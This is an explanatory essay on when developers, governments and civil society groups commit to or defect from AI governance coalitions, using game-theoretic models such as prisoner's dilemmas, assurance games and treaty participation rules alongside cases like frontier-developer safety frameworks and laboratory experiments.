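# When to commit and when to defect: timing in AI governance coalitions

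## The parties, their promises and the ways they break them

AI governance covers the laws, standards and promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on coalitions, which are groups of parties that act together on a rule or standard, with or without a formal agreement, while keeping separate interests. The usual members are companies that train AI models, governments and their regulators, and civil society groups such as charities, campaign organisations and research bodies. Frontier developers matter most among the companies. They are the few, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models are among the most capable.

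Members of a coalition make commitments, which are statements or acts that make a later choice harder to reverse. They defect when they refuse to carry out, weaken, leave or work against something they had agreed to or that others expected them to join. Because they rarely act at the same time, each has to decide whether to promise first or wait, whether to attach conditions, and when to leave a partner whose interests have changed.

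### What each party gains, and what it risks by going first

A developer gains protection from its competitors. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that the ordinary reasons to make safe products are weaker in AI. Those reasons are that customers pay more for safe products, accidents damage reputations, and courts and regulators punish carelessness. But buyers cannot judge a complex AI model, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Once companies race, each can move up a place by spending less on safety, and its rivals then do the same. They all end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. A joint commitment could prevent this cycle of safety cuts.

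A developer that restrains itself alone may fall behind its competitors. Safety testing takes money and time, and the company that releases a new type of system first can lock in customers and buy up scarce chips, data and researchers. The size of this loss is less certain than talk of races suggests. Askell and colleagues cite research in which latecomers often did better than pioneers because they could copy the leader's work and wait until the rules had settled. They present their analysis as the pessimistic case.

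Regulators know less about a model than its developers do, and the developers themselves understand it imperfectly, so a regulator writing rules alone can easily make them too strict or too lax. Voluntary commitments let officials watch a practice at work before they write it into law. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as one of their main benefits. A government that legislates before others do may see developers move abroad, and countries may then compete for them by offering lighter rules (although Askell and colleagues also cite work in which such competition raised standards). A government that accepts promises first runs a different risk, because industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off a law, and an official who has praised a voluntary scheme has a harder time arguing that it falls short.

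Civil society groups join coalitions for access. Membership lets them see drafts and company practice, and argue for outsiders, such as defendants whom courts assess with risk-scoring software the defendants did not choose. These groups have no product to withhold and cannot pass laws, so most of their bargaining power comes from their reputation. A group that endorses a scheme early has already given the companies what they wanted from it. Membership may also make public criticism awkward, and if the group loses its independence, its endorsement loses most of its value.

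### Promises, from weakest to strongest

Some commitments are harder to undo than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a study of a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, classes public statements as a relatively weak commitment device, because a party that breaks its word suffers only lost credibility and other social consequences. Vague wording makes a promise even easier to break. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values and was close to building artificial general intelligence first. An outsider would struggle to prove that a project had met those conditions.

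A joint pledge adds other signatories as witnesses, and often a deadline. In 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to set up a safety framework by an international AI summit in France the following year. A company that missed the deadline would stand out from those that met it, though each could decide how demanding its framework would be.

The published framework is a company policy. It can contain thresholds and duties precise enough for outsiders to compare with what the company does, but the company can also amend it, which is a weakness.

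An official code is a text that a public authority writes or endorses and invites companies to sign. Experience in older industries suggests that a regulator's backing matters a good deal. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation: Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because of its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

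A statute is the strongest kind of commitment, because it binds companies that never agreed to it and only lawmakers or courts can undo it. It either forbids a company to skimp on safety or makes skimping expensive. But the strength of a commitment is separate from how much it demands. A law that requires a company to publish a document demands far less than a company policy of halting development, and a party may well prefer a binding promise to do little over a weak promise to do a lot.

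### If-then commitments

Many of the company policies are built around if-then commitments. If a model reaches capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment essay gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

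Such a commitment appeals to a coalition because members need not agree on how soon the danger will come. A member who expects the dangerous capability next year can expect safeguards soon, while one who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than regular testing. But it is hard to tell when a model has reached that capability. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, so testers use easier substitutes, and a model that seems harmless may do better with different prompting or extra tools. A careful developer therefore sets the trigger for safeguards below the level of capability that would be dangerous.

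The wording of the "then" in these if-then commitments also matters. Under the policies in force in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause as much as needed to keep its safeguards on schedule. Google DeepMind said it would put work on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests, which allowed it to continue without pausing.

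A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if named others are bound too, or only if a stated event occurs. An if-then commitment is one kind, usually triggered by an event inside the company regardless of what rivals do. The first developer to reach the triggering capability may therefore have to stop while the others continue.

### Ways to defect

The most obvious way to defect is to refuse to sign. To outsiders, refusal can look the same as holding out, which means delaying to get better terms or avoid the burdens of joining. The difference may become clear only when the terms change. Other parties sign only the sections that match what they already do.

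Failure to carry out a promise is harder to see. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to any degree, that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is living up to an agreement, and that a company may fall short without having decided to. Its partners then have no clear breach to respond to. A company that rewrites its policy before it would break it avoids a breach altogether, because it can truthfully say that it has followed the policy in force.

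Leaving a coalition is public and usually final. It suits civil society groups better than companies, because a resignation makes news and these groups have few other sanctions. A company can lobby against a rule while keeping all its voluntary promises, and may cite that record to legislators as proof that they need not act. Whether this counts as defection depends on what its partners had reason to expect. If they took the promises as a step towards a law, they will feel cheated.

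Parties make most of these moves because they are tempted to free ride, gaining from others' restraint without exercising any themselves. The payoffs determine whether this temptation exists and how strong it is.

### Two situations that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

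In a prisoner's dilemma the numbers run like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 2 if both held back. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the game only by this ranking of outcomes for each player, from best to worst: defecting alone, cooperating together, defecting together, cooperating alone.

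In an assurance game, which writers also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, one comparison changes. Katzke and Futerman offer these numbers (their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order here is reversed):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to race if B races. If B restrains itself, A now prefers to do the same, because it gets 10 instead of 2. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and which one results depends on how confident each party is that the other will restrain itself. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. Under the general test given by Askell and colleagues, A should restrain itself if *p* times its payoff from joint restraint, plus (1 − *p*) times its payoff from restraining alone, exceeds its expected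 payoff from racing. Here that means 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma above, no value of *p* is high enough.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification between states could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. That holds for the payoffs they chose, in which restraining alone is only one point worse than racing together. If restraining alone scored −10 instead of 0, as it might for a state that feared being at a rival's mercy, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also restrain would rise from 11% to about 58%. Their own example also shows how fear of a rival can lead a state to race. In it, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It judges the two outcomes equally terrible, so it builds.

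### Why the order of moves matters more in one of them

If A moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and B can see the move, B still races whatever A has done. Racing earns B 3 rather than 2 if A restrained itself, and 1 rather than 0 if A raced. A foresees this and races too. Taking turns therefore doesn't change the outcome, and a developer that restrains itself first only benefits its rival. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests.

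In the assurance game, B restrains itself if A does, because that gives it 10 rather than 2. A foresees this and restrains itself first, so both reach the best outcome. A's visible first move takes the place of trust. This works only if the move is hard to reverse, because B relies on A not to change course after B has followed.

The two tables can also be combined by giving A the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the assurance game, as might happen if A thinks the dangers of AI are small and B thinks them large. If both choose at once, B expects A to race and races too, so one party's doubts are enough to prevent cooperation. If B restrains itself first, A exploits it. But if A goes first, it knows that B will copy whatever it does, so it restrains itself and gets 2 rather than the 1 it would get by racing. Cooperation therefore depends on the more tempted party going first,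 though in practice the worried party usually volunteers to.

### Which of the two describes AI?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, treats AI development as a contest in which defection is always the better choice and nobody can enforce an agreement. He cites the growth of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine, though two armies at war are a poor guide to companies that share customers and regulators. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that states are rational, put survival first and understand how dangerous the technology is. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a collection of test scenarios for AI models, match capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. When they had a language model sort risks by game, a typical risk fitted about three different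 games.

Whether the parties face a dilemma may depend on the amount of risk. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) earn 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, so within a round there is no dilemma, because racing is better even for the pair. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players 68, but the unsafe players may lose everything at the end. Once the chance of that exceeds about 13%, the safe pair does better, though unsafe play remains tempting in each round.

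In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. At high risk, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

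Developers who disagree about the danger of AI may have different incentives to cooperate or defect, so evidence that changes their minds can help a coalition as much as a better-drafted promise.

### The eight cases

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| October 2013 and October 2020 | Two digital-rights groups leave joint bodies with companies: the Electronic Frontier Foundation quits the Global Network Initiative, and Access Now quits the Partnership on AI |
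| July 2023 and May 2024 | Developers make voluntary commitments at the White House, then at a summit in Seoul |
| September 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and later drops the promise |
| 2024 to 2026 | California's governor vetoes one frontier AI bill and signs a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2026 |
| From July 2025 | Developers sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full, in part or not at all |
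| June and July 2025 | A deal in the US Senate to suspend state AI laws collapses |
| From July 2026 | Rival frontier developers make moves to slow down |
| September 2026 | Developers sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

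## Models of who commits first, and on what condition

With only two developers, any agreement has to include both. Once there is a third, two can go ahead without the other, and each developer has reason to hope it will be the one outside.

### Three developers and a pact of two

Suppose that developers A, B and C can each pause the training of new models for a year. A developer that pauses loses 4 in sales and competitive position. Each pause also makes everyone a little safer, which is worth 3 to each developer, including the one that pauses. If *k* developers pause, each of them gets 3*k* − 4, and each developer that carries on gets 3*k*.

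| Developers that pause | Each one that pauses earns | Each one that carries on earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A developer that pauses loses 4 and gains only 3 from its own pause, so it does better by 1 if it carries on, whatever the others do. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, all three carry on and each gets 0, though each would get 5 if all three paused.

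*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses the same cost and benefit to model a binding treaty. Countries decide whether to sign, then the signatories choose together what to do and the rest choose for themselves.

A pact between A and B is stable. Each earns 2, and if B left, A would be pausing alone at a loss, so A would stop too and both would get 0. C has no reason to join them, because it earns 6 outside and would earn 5 inside. For the same reason, C would leave a pact of all three. A and B would continue without it, because they would earn 2 each by continuing and nothing by giving up, and C would earn 6.

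Under Barrett's rule, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Here the ratio is 4/3, so two countries sign. Adding countries doesn't change that number, so with five countries and the same payoffs, two sign and three free ride. His earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that treaties no outside body can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource.

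Barrett reaches this result while assuming that every signatory keeps its word. The pact stays small because nobody has to sign. He applies the model only to states and warns against extending it to firms. Firms can write a contract that a court will enforce if the law lets them cooperate, but may be unable to negotiate openly if it doesn't. Developers who wanted to slow down together could be in either position, depending on how competition authorities saw the agreement.

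### The advantage of refusing early

Two developers will pause even without the third, so each wants to be the one that stays out, getting 6 while the other two get 2 each. Suppose that A acts first and makes its refusal hard to reverse, perhaps by signing contracts to deliver a new model next spring. B and C must then choose between 2 each and nothing, so they form the pact. A gains by committing early, but its commitment is to stay out of the pact. Each developer would give up as much as 4, the difference between the two payoffs, to commit to refusing before the others do.

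The economist Hal Varian studied this advantage for two people who pay towards something both will enjoy. In the simplest case of *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990), only one of them ends up paying, and whoever moves first can choose which. The published version, *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods* (1994), concludes that people supply less of the good when they move in turn than when they move together. (In a laboratory test, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, total contributions did fall, but the expected advantage of moving first did not appear.)

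The order matters most when the keener party goes first, because it may commit to contributing nothing and leave the less keen party to supply the smaller amount that party wants for itself. If the less keen party goes first, it contributes nothing, but the keener one supplies the larger amount. Varian also shows that if the two bid for the right to go first, the less keen party wins, because it gains more from free riding on a partner who contributes more. An auction would therefore produce the better order, in which more is supplied.

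In one of Varian's examples, the party that wants a public good more gains by refusing first to contribute only if the other party wants the good at least 37% as much. Otherwise the other would supply so little that the keener party would rather supply all of it itself. A developer far more worried than its rivals about an AI accident therefore gains little from threatening to do nothing.

Members of a pact can also pay an outsider to join. If A and B have a pact, C will join for any payment above 1. A and B would each gain 3 from C's pause, so they could pay 0.6 apiece and still raise their earnings from 2 to 4.4. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 included such a payment. Canada and Japan gave up hunting seals at sea in return for part of the yearly American and Russian harvest, according to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter by the United Nations food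 agency (FAO). But A and B would also like to be paid to stay, or to leave and earn 6, so the offer works only if they have already bound themselves to each other.

### A clause that requires all three

The pact could instead contain a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until all three have signed. In theory this solves the problem. If C refuses, nobody pauses and C gets 0, so C signs and gets 5. Signing is also safe, because the pact doesn't bind a signatory until the others have signed too.

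But if C refuses anyway, A and B have nothing, and they would do better to drop the clause and sign a new pact for two, which earns them 2 each. C can work this out too, so it refuses, waits for the new pact and collects 6. The threat therefore helps A and B only if it persuades C to sign.

By Barrett's test, such a clause is credible if the number of parties is no greater than the sum of the cost and the benefit, divided by the benefit. In the example that is 7/3, or about 2.33, so the clause would hold two developers together but not three. It would work for three if pausing had a cost of 7, because A and B would then lose 1 each by pausing without C, and so would stop pausing if C did. But a pause by all three would then be worth only 2 each, down from 5. Barrett finds throughout his model that large groups can hold together without outside enforcement when there is little to gain from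 cooperating. In one of his examples, 150 countries can all cooperate, but each bears a cost of 149, gets back 1 from each participant and ends up 1 better off.

Repeating the game makes the threat credible with two developers but not with three. Suppose the developers choose afresh every year, and one that breaks the pact must make amends by pausing alone for a year while the others continue. With two developers, the punisher earns 3 in that year and would earn only 2 by forgiving at once, so it punishes. With three, each of the two punishers earns 3 but could earn 5 by forgiving, so they forgive. Barrett concludes that a punishment is credible only if the punishers, after conferring, would still want to impose it.

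Some treaties show signs of this difficulty. The agreement between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan to control desert locusts ends if membership falls below three, "unless the remaining two Members of the Commission decide to continue". That exception lets the last two members do what A and B would want to do. Under the Fur Seal Treaty's harsher rule, any party could respond to an unresolved violation by giving notice to end the whole agreement nine months later. FAO regards this as a strong incentive to comply, since all four countries would have lost from a return to unrestricted hunting.

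Most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require. Barrett takes this to suggest that the clauses mainly help willing countries coordinate and do little to force free riders to join. Such a clause gives real assurance to a company that would gladly pause with two others but is afraid of being the only one.

Penalizing outsiders does more to bring free riders in. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, restricts trade between members and non-members. In the example, any penalty that lowers an outsider's payoff by more than 1 would be enough, such as losing access to a large market. The members must also be willing to impose the penalty, which may hurt them too.

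### When a visible first move brings the others in

The example's lesson reverses if a pause achieves nothing unless all three developers join. Suppose a single developer racing ahead is enough to cause the accident. If all three pause, each earns 6. If any of them carries on, each developer that paused loses 4 and the rest get 0. No developer now gains by staying out while the others pause.

If all three choose at once, A should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that both others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 63% confidence in each. If they move in turn, and each move is visible and final, A doesn't need that confidence, as in the two-player assurance game. Once A and B have paused, C gets 6 by joining and 0 by carrying on, so C will join. B can therefore safely follow A, and A can safely go first. The same would be true of a chain of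 ten developers, whereas in the original example each additional developer would be another free rider. But the chain fails if even one developer doesn't value the result enough to join.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find this kind of chain in a race between two firms. Each firm develops its technology until it stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits rises with the more advanced firm's technology. Because each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms. The stopping point suits the firms but may still be dangerous for everyone else, since the firms weigh disaster only against their own profits.

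When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect. When a firm thinks it quite likely that its rival is the type that never stops, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse up to a point, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

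A slowdown can also fail because the rival ignores it. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms can pause and restart. In one case, a firm with a small lead keeps its capabilities level with safety research until its rival catches up, then races again, while the rival races throughout. Slowing down lowers the leader's earnings by only about 1.5%, from 0.3448 to 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, but the leader gets nothing in return. If the rival's strategy is instead to keep pace with safety research once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent restraint, and the leader gains from starting it.

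In January 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But in the original example each developer also prefers a payoff of 5 to a payoff of 0, and a developer that intended to stay outside would have good reason to say the same thing.

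### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment can produce a similar chain even in the original example, where each party always does better by carrying on. Suppose A binds itself to pause if, and only if, both B and C pause. If B then pauses, C gets 5 by pausing too and only 3 by carrying on, because A would also carry on. So C pauses. If B carries on, C would lose by pausing alone, so nobody pauses and B gets 0. B therefore pauses to get 5. A's commitment has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game for B and C.

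Whether A should make this conditional promise depends on what B and C would do without it. A earns 5 from the promise. If B and C could make a binding pact of their own, A would earn 6 by refusing outright, so promising would be an act of generosity that leaves A 1 worse off. If they couldn't, everyone would carry on after a refusal and A would get nothing, so the promise is A's best move.

B and C can use the same device against a likely holdout. If they irrevocably promise, before A commits, to pause only if all three do, then A gets 0 by refusing and 5 by joining. If A refuses first, B and C do better to settle for a pact of two. The outcome depends on who commits first and whether they can back out. The minimum participation clause failed because A and B could drop it. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) analyses pledges whose size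 depends on what others later give, under different assumptions about how well the players can commit.

"I will if you will" also has a logical difficulty, because each side may wait for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes a setting that removes this difficulty. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program to decide for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. The simplest cooperative program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by changing the code, because the other program would then defect.

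A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues list company bylaws and constitutions among the devices that can serve as programs. The comparison is loose, though, because a board can amend its bylaws after a rival has read them, and nobody can prove how a board will vote.

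### Giving up a little at a time

Parties who can't make binding promises may still be able to trust each other with small amounts. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that anyone who cheated would gain little and lose the rest of the exchange. Economists later built formal models of such gradual cooperation, among them Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews in 2000, and Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas in 2002.

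Suppose two rivals take turns making concessions, such as opening a laboratory to inspectors or delaying a product. When one side loses *x* by making a concession, the other gains 2*x*. Each concession is *r* times the size of the one before, and a gain one move later is worth 90% as much as the same gain now. If either side stops, so does the other.

The side whose turn it is gives up *x* now. On the next move it receives a concession worth 2*rx*, which it values today at 0.9 × 2*rx*. Continuing is worthwhile only if that is at least *x*, so *r* must be at least 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56. The steps therefore can't shrink too quickly, which limits the size of the first one. If they shrink by a constant ratio, the first is a fraction 1 − *r* of the total, or at most about 44%.

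With *r* at 0.6, the steps are 40%, 24%, 14.4%, 8.6% and so on, and the first five make up 92% of the whole. If one side quits partway through, the other loses only its latest step. If the rivals care less about the future and value a gain one move later at only 60%, *r* must be at least 0.83 and the first step can be no more than 17%. Quicker moves and quicker checking lower the minimum *r* and allow a larger first step, because each side waits less for its reward.

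Neither side will want to start. If the concessions add up to 100 and *r* is 0.6, the side that goes first gains only about 4.5, while the other gains about 82. Smaller steps share the gains more evenly but take longer. With *r* at 0.9, the first step is only 10, and the side that goes first gains about 18 while the other gains about 35. A party that insists on caution at the start therefore also gets a fairer deal, but the two sides gain less in total.

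An exchange of concessions breaks down if both sides know which step is last. The side that owes the last concession gets nothing in return, so it won't make it. The concession before that then becomes the last, and the side that owes it won't make it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither side concedes anything. The exchange can still work if neither side knows which step will be last, or if a law or contract guarantees the last concession.

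It can also survive if finishing brings a reward of its own. Varian mentions a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry in which two people take turns contributing to a joint project that is worth nothing until it is complete. Someone who is one small contribution away from finishing the project has a good reason to make it. A pause that works only if everyone joins gives the last developer the same kind of reason to join, whereas in the original example the last developer to pause always loses 1.

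### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to make a promise believable in an international crisis. A leader can tie his hands, for instance by making a public threat that his own voters will punish him for abandoning. Or he can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops.

In the three-developer example, a developer always gains 1 by breaking a promise to pause, so any penalty greater than 1 is enough to make it keep the promise. It could deposit money with a third party that it would lose by breaking the promise, sign a contract with penalties, or support a law that would fine it.

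Sunk costs work less directly. A developer that has spent 2 on a safety team can't get it back whatever it does next, and it still gains 1 more by carrying on than by pausing. The spending can persuade others only if an insincere developer would be unwilling to match it. If B and C would pause because they believed A, an A that secretly meant to carry on would gain 6, so the spending has to cost an insincere developer more than 6 for others to have reason to believe A. Many sincere developers couldn't afford that either. Spending helps more when it changes the later choice. If A builds a business that depends less on new models, and this cuts the cost of its pause from 4 to 2, it will want to pause even when nobody else does.

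Neither method gets anyone to sign. A developer that can bind itself in advance can commit to refusing as easily as to pausing, and in the original example refusing earns more. This is why Varian finds that the ability to commit makes free riding worse. In Barrett's model, a group that can credibly deter its members from leaving has already deterred them from cheating, because the most harm a cheat can do is to behave as if it had left. Coalition designers may therefore do better to address what happens to outsiders before they work on penalties for members.

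### When the promise falls due

The best plan available to a party can become the wrong one by the time the party has to carry it out, even if the party has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard account is a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott.

Suppose three developers agree to pause in turn, with A going this year, B next year and C the year after. Each expects a net gain of 5 if all three pause. By the third year, C has already gained 6 from the other two pauses. It would lose 4 and gain 3 by pausing itself, so it keeps developing. C may have been sincere when it signed, but A and B can foresee its choice from the start, and if they do, they never pause. Putting C first would move the problem to whoever is now last. To fix it, the last developer has to bind itself to pausing before the first one pauses.

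If-then commitments follow the same pattern. A developer gains goodwill from customers, staff and officials as soon as it makes the promise. The burden of keeping it comes later, after the developer has had much of the benefit. By then it may also be under more commercial pressure, since a model that has just become dangerous is probably one that customers want.

Outsiders find it hard to tell an honest change of mind from an opportunistic one, because a developer that drops a promise can nearly always point to something that has changed, such as a new rival, test result or law. An escape clause at least requires a party to name in advance the changes that would let it suspend an obligation.

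### Waiting to learn, and hurrying to be first

The prospect of new information is also a good reason to delay committing. Suppose a binding pause costs a developer 4 and is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to it. Committing now is worth 1 on average. If the developer waits a year to learn the value and commits only if it is 10, it gains 6 half the time. That averages 3, or 2.7 if a gain a year from now is worth 90% of the same gain today. But if the two possible values were 6 and 4, committing now would still be worth 1 and waiting only 0.9.

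*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI tools, proves that more uncertainty around the same average leaves the value of committing now unchanged and raises the value of waiting. More uncertainty can also raise the value of a small trial, which limits losses and teaches the company something. So a party that is unsure how dangerous AI will become can make a small commitment, such as regular testing, and learn from it, rather than making a full promise or none.

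Waiting looks much worse when a rival may move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who can each deploy an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and takes most of a prize *V*, while the other gets a share *S*. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and both players lose *D*.

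The first player's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other's is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above what Tan calls the preemption threshold, *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which doesn't depend on *D*. Deploying first has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above a survival threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. There, each player deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more by letting the other go first.

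Some illustrative numbers show how this behaves, with *I* at 1 and a 90% chance that the system is safe:

| Cost of catastrophe, *D* | Other player's share, *S* | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 3.70 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 6.17 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Doubling the size of the catastrophe doesn't delay deployment. It only widens the range of prizes over which the players deploy at an expected loss. Giving the loser 40% of the prize closes that range completely, because coming second is no longer so bad. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works out the general condition for the region to exist, which is that *D* exceeds *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). (Tan prints a different condition, which still contains *V* and doesn't follow from his two thresholds.)

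The catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares going first only with going second, leaving out the case where both players hold back and no catastrophe occurs. He justifies this on the ground that the race is already under way, so each player must assume the other will deploy. He contrasts his model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can cooperate stably once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, a large enough risk also restrains both firms, because each sees the other stop and responds. The size of the danger therefore matters if a player expects the other to respond to its restraint, which never happens in Tan's model.

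The model also can't show how the value of waiting compares with the pressure to go first. Tan describes *V* as changing unpredictably over time, as models of waiting usually do, but his thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment. He leaves it to later work to value the option to wait.

A developer deploys even sooner if it trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose the loser gets nothing, *D* is 20, and a developer believes its own system would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 88%. This two-point gap lowers its preemption threshold from 1.11 to 0.67. In this model, the developers that most fear a catastrophe deploy soonest if they also think they are the most careful.

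Besides sharing the prize, Tan proposes making the player that deploys an unsafe system privately liable. Only that player bears the liability, so it doesn't cancel out, and Tan calculates that the suicide region disappears when the liability reaches 2*D*. Nobody could collect it after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers, because the same alignment failures can also cause smaller disasters and a developer can't know beforehand which kind it will get.

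## Experiments, alliances and industry pacts: what held and what broke

The models above mostly assume that each party works out the consequences of every move and cares only about its own payoff. Economists have tested several of them by paying students to play the games. Political scientists and business researchers have counted how often states and companies kept real promises. The experiments isolate causes well, though the students play for only a few pounds or dollars. The records cover larger stakes, such as war and pollution, but it is hard to tell what a promise changed because the parties chose their own partners and promises.

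### Letting the better-informed party go first

In *After you* (2005), Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund paired 144 University of Nottingham students for 18 rounds, with new partners each round. In each round a student could choose A, which paid that student alone 40 pence, or B, which paid both students 0, 30 or 60 pence each. One student in each pair knew how much B would pay, and the other knew only the odds. B paid each student less than 40 pence on average, so an uninformed student with no other information should choose A.

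The 30 pence case shows why the order of choices matters. An informed student who chooses B alone gets 30 pence, which is worse than 40, but if both students choose B they get 60 each. If the uninformed student sees the informed student choose B, he learns that B is not worthless, which makes B the better bet for him. The informed student can foresee this and choose B. If the choices are hidden, she should choose B only when it pays 60 pence.

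In one version of the experiment, each pair voted on whether to reveal the informed student's choice before the other student chose. Both had to agree, and most pairs did. The uninformed students usually copied the choice they saw, and the results came close to the best possible. The results were almost as good when the experimenters imposed this order. However, pairs that voted and failed to agree contributed less than pairs that had to choose at the same time, perhaps because voting against taking turns made a partner look uncooperative.

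A developer whose tests reveal a danger is in a similar position to the informed students, since its rivals can learn from seeing it hold back. But the students had no reason to mislead anyone. When B was worth nothing, they lost 40 pence by choosing it and gained nothing if others copied them. A developer ahead of its rivals might gain a lot if they copied its pause, even if it thought the danger was slight, so they can learn less from its pause.

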